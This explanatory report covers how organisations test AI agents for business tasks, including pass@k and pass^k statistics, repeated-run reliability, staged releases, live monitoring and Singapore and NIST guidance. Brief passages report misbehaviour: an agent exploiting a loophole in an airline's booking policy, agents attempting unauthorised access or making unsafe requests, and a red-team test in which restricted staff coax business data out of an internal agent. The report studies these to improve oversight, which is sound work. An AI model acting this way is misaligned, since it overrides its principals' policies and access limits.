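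Process checks are worth the effort when the organisation owes somebody the step itself, such as a notice, a request for consent or an independent approval. They are also necessary when a temporary mistake can do lasting damage. For example, if a bank discloses a customer's details, the disclosure can't be undone even if the bank's database ends up in the right state. Similarly, refunding a payment doesn't change the fact that it was made without authorisation.

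Most office jobs contain both kinds of work, so a task may need a strict rule for one step and none for the next. BizAgentBench handles this by setting conditions instead of prescribing a script. The approval must come before the payment, and the balance must never fall below the minimum, but the agent can otherwise complete the task in any way. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their checks accepted valid alternative routes and rejected deliberate violations.

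Conditions like these work well for payments and access rights because the software records who approved what and when. They work less well for investigations. If an agent closes a security alert as harmless, code can confirm that it opened the login records first, but a judge or a person has to assess whether it took any notice of what they contained.

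## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

An agent that passes both the end-state check and the process check on one run may still fail the same task on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent based on Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The model wrote the same text for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

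The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely token every time. But rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the output slightly, and one different word early on can lead the agent to take a different approach. In their experiments, temperature zero didn't make scores steadier, and it cut the success rate of an agent running on DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%.

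### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

To estimate pass@1, pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k) for one task, a tester runs it n times and counts the successes, c:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The pass@k formula gives 1 minus the share of those choices that contain only failures, and the pass^k formula gives the share that contain only successes. The tester calculates both figures for each task, then averages each one over all the tasks.

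Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of those runs. In 3,003 of them all five runs succeeded, and in just one all five failed:

pass@1 = 15 / 20 = 0.75

pass^5 = 3,003 / 15,504 ≈ 0.19

pass@5 = 1 − 1 / 15,504 ≈ 0.9999

The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or quite poor on the same task, depending on the measure. Pass@5 is the right measure if someone can check the results and keep any that works, as when a programmer asks for five versions of a fix and tests each one. Pass^5 suits a process that has to work every time.

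Pass@k can mislead even as a measure of skill. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that on an unchanging test, a program could match an agent's pass@k by storing one successful run and replaying it blindly.

A common shortcut for estimating pass^k is to raise the success rate to the kth power, which in this example gives 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24 instead of 0.19. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this estimate is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

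### Thinkingbox's results

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of Thinkingbox's 507 business tasks. These seven had the highest pass@1:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20 as published | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
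| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it fell from 57.37% on pass@1 to 17.60% on pass^20. Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 66.50% to 47.53%. It nearly tied with GPT-5.4 on pass@1 but passed almost twice as many tasks in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and a close second on pass^20, so a company that chose a model by its average score could easily overlook one of the two most consistent models.

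Li and colleagues used the shortcut, so most of the published pass^20 figures are a little too high. They chose it because the standard formula gives 0 to any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. With the shortcut, a task passed in 19 of 20 runs adds 0.36 to the total instead of 0. Under a strict count, which includes only tasks passed in all 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B passed 38 tasks (7.5%), Kimi-K3 passed 68 (13.4%), and GPT-6 Astra passed 45.6%. Opus 5's published figure of 47.53% equals the share of tasks it passed in every run, so it appears to come from a strict count.

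The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time also depends on the type of task. Li and colleagues used the same software to run GPT-5.4 five times on each of 164 short Python exercises. It solved 97% of them at least once and 88% all five times. The comparison with the business tasks isn't exact, because succeeding 20 times is harder than succeeding five times, but the exercises also involve no customer, company policy or records to change. The gap on longer programming tasks is closer to the gap on the business tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) and pass^3 (success in all three).

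### Which work to hand over

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task would be about 0.0003 (0.665²⁰). Its pass^20 is more than a thousand times higher because its successes are concentrated in certain tasks. It passed 241 tasks in every run, failed 106 in every run, and succeeded in about 60% of its runs on the other 160. Each of the 241 tasks adds 1 to the total for any k. This is why Milletarì and Kundu calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

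The figure of 0.0003 means that if 20 customers arrive with requests drawn at random from the whole set, Opus 5 has about a 0.03% chance of handling all 20 correctly. A business might care more about this than about the model's pass^20 of 47.53%, which is the chance that it succeeds every time when somebody picks one task and repeats it 20 times.

An organisation would therefore be unwise to let Opus 5 handle the whole mixture of requests unsupervised. It could still gain a lot by giving the agent only the kinds of request it nearly always completes and sending the rest to people. Kimi-K3 would be much harder to use this way, because it completed 408 of the 507 tasks in some runs but not in others.

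Dividing the work like this requires a way to recognise suitable requests before the agent starts. The business area is only a rough guide. Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7% of its retail runs and 50.0% of its hotel-booking runs, so even in its best area it failed nearly a fifth of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 68.1% on hotel booking, which suggests an organisation may want different models for different jobs.

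An agent can also get a perfect record on a task by luck. If its true success rate is 90%, it has a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row, so an organisation that selects tasks with perfect records should test them again. Selecting tasks from a single run is much less reliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five repeats, only 12 passed every time. On repeat runs, results tended to be worse for tasks with a recorded success and better for those with a recorded failure. These changes cancelled out, so the average score did not reveal the problem.

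### How many runs and how many tasks

To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one task, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. Based on Li and colleagues' estimates, which exclude the simulated user and the judge, a Thinkingbox run costs about 32 cents with Opus 5 and 9 cents with GPT-5.4, so 300 runs would cost about $95 and $26 respectively. That is cheap for a process that moves money, but testing all 507 tasks this way with Opus 5 would cost about $48,000.

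Running the same tasks more often doesn't make up for having too few of them. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

variance = τ² / M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / (M × N)

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the agent's true success rate on a task. τ² measures how much ρ varies from task to task, and E is the average over tasks. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second.

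In simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. The true success rate on similar tasks could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 63%.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that tasks within one application share menus and routines, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together. Confidence intervals that ignore this correlation are much too narrow. Li and colleagues give Opus 5 an interval of 62.8% to 70.2% on pass@1, but the 507 tasks come from only five invented companies, so the model's success rate at a sixth company could easily fall outside that range.

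Comparing two agents on the same fixed set of tasks is easier, because the first term of the formula drops out and extra runs do help. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times on the full set. The score for a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes, so a typical reported improvement of two or three points could be noise.

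At the typical noise level measured, a tester needs about 36 passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point improvement, about 9 for a 2-point improvement, and 2 for a 5-point improvement. These figures are for 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, an organisation would see about three times as much noise and would need about 14 passes to detect a 5-point difference.

An average can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version that Li and colleagues had trained further on similar tasks. The extra training raised pass@1 from 51.70% to 60.78%. The success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the changes were clearly distinguishable from chance, so many of the apparent declines may not be real. But an organisation that relies on a few tasks needs to check performance on those tasks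 before it switches models. The extra training hardly changed pass@20, so it mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes.

### Reworded requests and faulty tools

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose 12 measures that cover what happens when a customer words a request differently or a tool stops responding, which repeating an identical task doesn't show. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that aren't faulty.

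One study ran each task five times and scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, one that passes 75% of the time scores 0.25, and one that passes half the time scores 0. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, the measure means little without the success rate. Even the newest models had only modest consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

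Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each request five times as a hurried person might, with typos, abbreviations and missing words but the same facts. They divided the success rate on the rewritten requests by the rate on the originals. Models differed widely on this measure, and the latest ones generally did somewhat better.

The models seemed to cope well with technical faults, but too few faults may have reached them to test this properly. The software introduced a fault, such as a timeout, in 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. If the experiment worked that way, the agent would have received an error in only about 2% of calls.

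A tool can carry out an action and still report an error, so an agent that tries again repeats the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares an ordinary agent with one that has an added software layer to verify its tool calls. On a task that involved activating a customer's account, the ordinary agent's success rate fell from 92% at the lowest fault level to 64% at the highest, while the agent with verification succeeded every time. On an invoice task, both agents succeeded at least 96% of the time at every fault level. Verification helps most where repeating an action does harm, such as sending a customer the same message twice.

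*SSCBench* (2026) points out that after a tool returns false information, later calls may reveal the truth in time, too late or not at all. Repeating a false account balance to a customer isn't evidence of carelessness if nothing the agent could see contradicted it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, reworded requests and faults in a single test, but with 20 tasks and two runs per combination, it could detect only large effects. The models it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

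### Knowing when to stop

An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can flag its probable failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. For that, the agent must report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Recent models had generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest were worse than earlier ones.

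Reliability matters more when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

Stopping at the right moment is a separate skill. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests coding agents that hit a fault during a repair, defines two opposite mistakes. An agent persists too long if it has enough evidence that it can't get past the fault but keeps making useless calls, uses up its budget or resorts to unsafe requests. It hands over too early if it stops before it has that evidence or gives up on a fault it could have overcome. The experiments compare agents with and without a tool for escalating the problem, to see whether the tool reduces the first mistake without increasing the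 second.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) extends the question to ordinary requests that turn out, sometimes partway through the task, to be impossible, unjustified or harmful. The agent should complete these requests if the inputs are slightly different, so it has to decide based on what it finds in the records rather than the request's wording.

Repeated runs can show whether an agent makes the right decisions consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks in which the right decision may be to continue, divert or stop. On the 48 tasks where it should have continued, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts (pass@3) on 54%, and in all three (pass^3) on 31%. On the 18 tasks where it should have diverted, it never got every decision right, so both scores were zero. The gap between them, which testers often use as a sign of unreliability,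 was therefore also zero. Most of the 13 agents tested did no better on these tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, got all three attempts right on only 11% of them.

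## How organisations test agents before and after release

Many organisations deploy agents without building a benchmark for them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots. Fifteen teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected results and relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, which compare the outcomes of two versions of an agent given to different users.

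### What teams were doing in 2025

The researchers also surveyed people who build agents. Of the 306 who responded, 86 worked on an agent in production or a pilot, but every question was optional and only 31 of them answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% used human review, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several answers, so the figure includes every team that used human review, whether or not they relied mainly on it.

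With 31 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't, because Pan and colleagues found many of the respondents through their own networks and events. They suggest treating the results as qualitative evidence rather than as estimates of how common each practice is.

The interviews help explain why teams use people to evaluate their agents. Regulated fields have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One team adapts its agent so heavily to each client that a standard test wouldn't fit. Many results are also hard to check quickly. A team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval may learn of a mistake only when someone loses money or a patient has to wait.

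Most of the agents did short tasks. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran for no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Thinkingbox's tasks take four to nine actions on average, while BizAgentBench's take about 112 tool calls, so Thinkingbox's are much closer to what these organisations had deployed. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the team had set the main stages in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

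The study ended in November 2025, and agents can now work for much longer without help. In a talk at Anthropic's developer conference, *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, Ryhl (2026) argues that current testing methods are insufficient for agents that spend hours on complex tasks.

### Choosing tasks from real work

The most detailed public advice on building tests comes from companies that profit when customers use more AI. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, and Amazon sells an evaluation service and its own agents. Anthropic says that a team with good tests can adopt a new model in days while others spend weeks, and it benefits commercially when customers adopt its new models. The companies support their advice with stories from their own teams and customers, but none of the three compares teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

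Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A team can find them in known bugs, complaints to customer support and the checks it already does by hand before each release. A set this small is enough at first because most changes to a new agent have large effects. Later, when the effects are smaller, the team needs a larger set or many repeats to detect an improvement.

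OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system, sorting the errors into types and counting each type. It then recommends adding cases that are rare but expensive to get wrong.

In February 2026, AWS's *Evaluating AI agents* described how Amazon tests some of its own agents. The shopping assistant has hundreds or sometimes thousands of tools, so its team checks whether it picks the right tool and fills in the right details. A language model writes these tests from logs of past tool calls. For the customer-service agent, the team matches anonymised past questions with what each customer wanted, then checks whether the agent sends each question to the right specialist.

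Logs provide many realistic cases, but they can't include requests that nobody has made yet, and the actions they record aren't always correct. The post lists more than 20 measures but reports no scores.

A test set also needs cases in which the agent should hold back. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced an agent that searched for almost everything. A test set for a refund agent needs a similar balance between claims the agent should pay and claims it should refuse.

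### Deciding what counts as a pass

Under Anthropic's rule, two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a run. The team should also write a reference solution for each task. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a faulty task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some of its tasks gave the agent a target score lower than the one the grader required. Models that followed the instruction therefore failed and did worse than those that ignored it.

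Engineers often can't define the pass conditions alone. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that turns promising emails into sales demonstrations "while staying on brand", a condition that only the sales staff can explain. It recommends that the sales staff and engineers write down what success looks like at every step, and what to avoid.

The owner of a business process has to be involved in evaluating an agent that carries it out, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the model had found a better solution for the customer. An airline might well disagree, and whether the agent passes should depend on what the airline wants its policy to achieve.

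AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* describes a stricter pass condition. The agent, which AWS sells, investigates faults in customers' cloud software. For one test, the team runs an application made of several connected services and installs an update that removes a permission to store files. An alarm goes off and the agent starts investigating. It passes only if it identifies the faulty update as the cause, traces the effects through the other services and supports its conclusion with the right evidence. An LLM judge compares its report with the known answer.

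When an agent investigates a problem, its reasoning is part of the product, because the engineer who has to act on the report needs the evidence as well as the conclusion. Grading the reasoning can therefore fit Anthropic's usual advice to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Checking only the conclusion would give credit to an agent that blamed the latest update every time, whenever that happened to be right.

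### Rerunning tests and reading traces

Anthropic separates tests of what an agent can't yet do well from regression tests, which check that it can still do what it used to. A regression set should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a warning. Tasks move from the first set to the second as the agent masters them. Descript, the video-editing company, keeps two such sets. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that Descript's tests replay real users' projects and give results on quality, cost, speed and errors less than six hours after a model change. The process also uses signs that users are dissatisfied.

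Changing the model is an especially good reason to retest the agent. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one could break their agent's workflow.

Developers can be tempted to skip slow tests. At AWS, setting up a scenario can take 20 minutes and the investigation another 10 to 20. The team found that developers would settle for a single pass before releasing a change, so it now keeps the test applications running and lets developers restart a failed run from a chosen point.

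The team also repeats a scenario before changing anything. In one baseline of seven runs, the agent found four of the six relevant clues in the first run and five in the last. A developer who had made a change in between might have wrongly credited it for the difference. The team therefore decides in advance which measures a change should improve, and advises rejecting the change if it doesn't improve them, even if it took a long time to write.

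Its reports use pass^k differently from the earlier definition. In them, an agent that passes one of three runs gets a pass^3 of 0.33, which is its ordinary success rate. Cubing that rate, as Anthropic does to estimate the chance of passing all three, gives about 0.04. Anyone comparing reliability figures from different companies has to check how each was calculated.

To find out why a run failed, the team reads through the trace, marks each step as a pass or a fail and notes the reason. This is tedious, as one run shown in the post lasted 25 minutes and contained 454 recorded operations. But reading a single failure usually turns up several improvements. In one step, for example, the agent was retrieving log records with a field it didn't need, and removing that field could halve the text it had to read.

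### Official guidance

None of the main government documents on testing agents is binding.

| Document | Issued | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | January 2026, revised in May | Voluntary | Testing, gradual release and monitoring of an organisation's agents |
| NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Voluntary, first public draft | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks |
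| NIST AI 200-2 | August 2026 | First public draft | Designing a test around an organisation's own goals |

Singapore's is the most specific about agents at work. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's media and technology regulator, asks organisations to test whether an agent:

- completes the whole task accurately
- follows procedures and asks for human approval when it should
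- calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions
- copes with errors and unusual cases

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends repeating tests, varying the inputs slightly, and testing agents together if they will work together. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore is also preparing separate guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI).

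The framework's case studies are more useful than its general advice. In one, the property company City Developments Limited worried that its internal agent might reveal business information to staff who weren't entitled to it. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering covered four areas of the business using seven accounts with different access rights. They logged in as a restricted user and approached a forbidden subject indirectly over several messages, for instance by using a property account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those an authorised user received. A test that only checked whether answers were correct would have missed a leak, because leaked information can be accurate.

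Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent helped people apply for social assistance and often put irrelevant personal details in the application. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated including all available information as a requirement. The testers could then write more specific instructions.

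NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance for technical staff who test models and agents, including at organisations that only deploy them, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues, objects to the draft's concentration on capability. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They also want testers to report the worst failures as well as the average, since an agent that rarely fails but sometimes deletes a database may be less acceptable than one that often makes harmless mistakes.

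Their objection matters more for deployers than for laboratories, because a laboratory can learn something from an average over many tasks, while a company needs to know how its one agent behaves when it performs poorly.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what such a company needs. It gives a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from the organisation's objectives, and it covers agents along with other kinds of AI. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. International guidance is even more limited. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI evaluation, excludes agent tests and refers readers to NIST's first draft, among other sources.

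### Limiting the first release

An organisation can try an agent on real work without letting it change anything. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues has an agent that investigates software faults and writes reports, which engineers read before they change the live system. Another team's agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. Agents that can make changes may have to work in an isolated copy of the system first, where fixed rules are used to check the result.

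When staff see the agent's answer before deciding, their review is useful as a safeguard but weaker as a test, because they may simply accept the answer. For a fair comparison, the organisation would need to have employees decide the same cases without seeing the agent's answer, then investigate the disagreements, since the employee won't always be right.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The only way to find out which is to examine some of the approved cases more closely.

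The next step is to let the agent act, but only for some users or on some systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began using two coding agents in October 2025. At first it gave them only to its own employees, limited them to their built-in tools and kept them away from critical systems. Meanwhile it built central logging and a way to connect the agents safely to approved outside tools. When IMDA published the case in May 2026, GovTech was beginning a second phase, which extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to contractors.

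GovTech learned from the first phase that constant approval requests were a burden on users, so it let them run the agents in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval. The case study explains how GovTech limited the damage the agents could do, but it gives no figures on errors or incidents that would show how large the risk was.

### Checking live work

Once an agent handles real cases, nobody has a list of the right answers, so someone has to work them out afterwards for at least some cases. At AWS, the team that builds the fault-investigation agent takes turns reading samples of its real runs and marking whether its conclusions were accurate. Poor runs become new test scenarios.

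Pan and colleagues found teams in which a language model rates its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts check the answers with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. OpenAI similarly recommends sampling logs on a schedule and sending ambiguous or costly cases to experts.

Low-rated cases and randomly sampled cases have to be kept separate in the statistics. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases in a month. Experts check all 200 low-rated cases and find 40 errors, then check 40 of the other 800 at random and find one. The error rate among the checked cases is 41 out of 240, or 17%. But at a rate of one error in 40, the other 800 cases would contain about 20 errors, so the best estimate for the whole month is 60 errors, or 6%. If the experts correct every error they find, about 19 remain. That estimate is very uncertain, because one error in a sample of 40 is compatible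 with anything from about one error in the 800 to about 100. A company that wants to know how many mistakes reach its customers would have to check many more of the cases that were not rated low.

Some errors show up later without anyone checking for them, when a customer reopens a case, a shop reverses a payment, or a second employee has to redo the work. AWS recommends tracking customer satisfaction and how many customers have their problem solved at the first contact. Such measures take little extra work because the company's systems already record them, and they reflect what the business cares about. But they miss many errors, because a customer may give up instead of complaining, and an employee who receives more access than he should has no reason to report it. Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues considered most of the failed runs successful, so a company can't rely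 on customer satisfaction as evidence that its records are correct.

Late signals are also hard to attribute. If reopened cases rise after an update, the cause could be the agent, a new product or a busy season. An A/B test helps isolate the agent's effect by randomly assigning customers to the old and new versions during the same period. Anthropic warns that such a test can take days or weeks, needs plenty of traffic and leaves it largely unclear why one version did better. It also exposes real customers to the worse version.

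IMDA recommends automatic alerts when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too many times. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should stop the agent until a person has looked into it. IMDA also recommends a review whenever the agent is changed, with a lighter one for small edits to its instructions and a full one for a new model. The lighter review is questionable because the AWS team found that developers often edit an agent's instructions until one or two failing tests pass, and it warns that such edits can do harm elsewhere that a limited set of tests won't catch.

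### Test scores and live results

Very few published cases give both an agent's test score and its results on the same kind of live work. Without both, outsiders can't tell how well the test predicted live performance. The AWS team tests its agent before release and grades samples of its real runs, so it presumably has both figures, but its account gives neither an overall test score nor the share of live runs that were accurate. Researchers at Princeton University refer to a growing number of field reports in which agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks, but their own evidence comes entirely from benchmarks.

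Tests can also underestimate a model. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short tasks that the model had to solve in one attempt. These tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work, so Qodo built a new set that captured them. This account comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and includes no figures.

The clearest published comparison of test scores with live results is still the university network trial by Lin and colleagues. Two harnesses running GPT-5 did almost equally well on Cybench but very differently on the live network. This was a single trial of hacking agents, with one run per harness, so it can't show how much test scores and live results usually differ. There is no equally direct public comparison for agents that handle refunds, access requests or security alerts.
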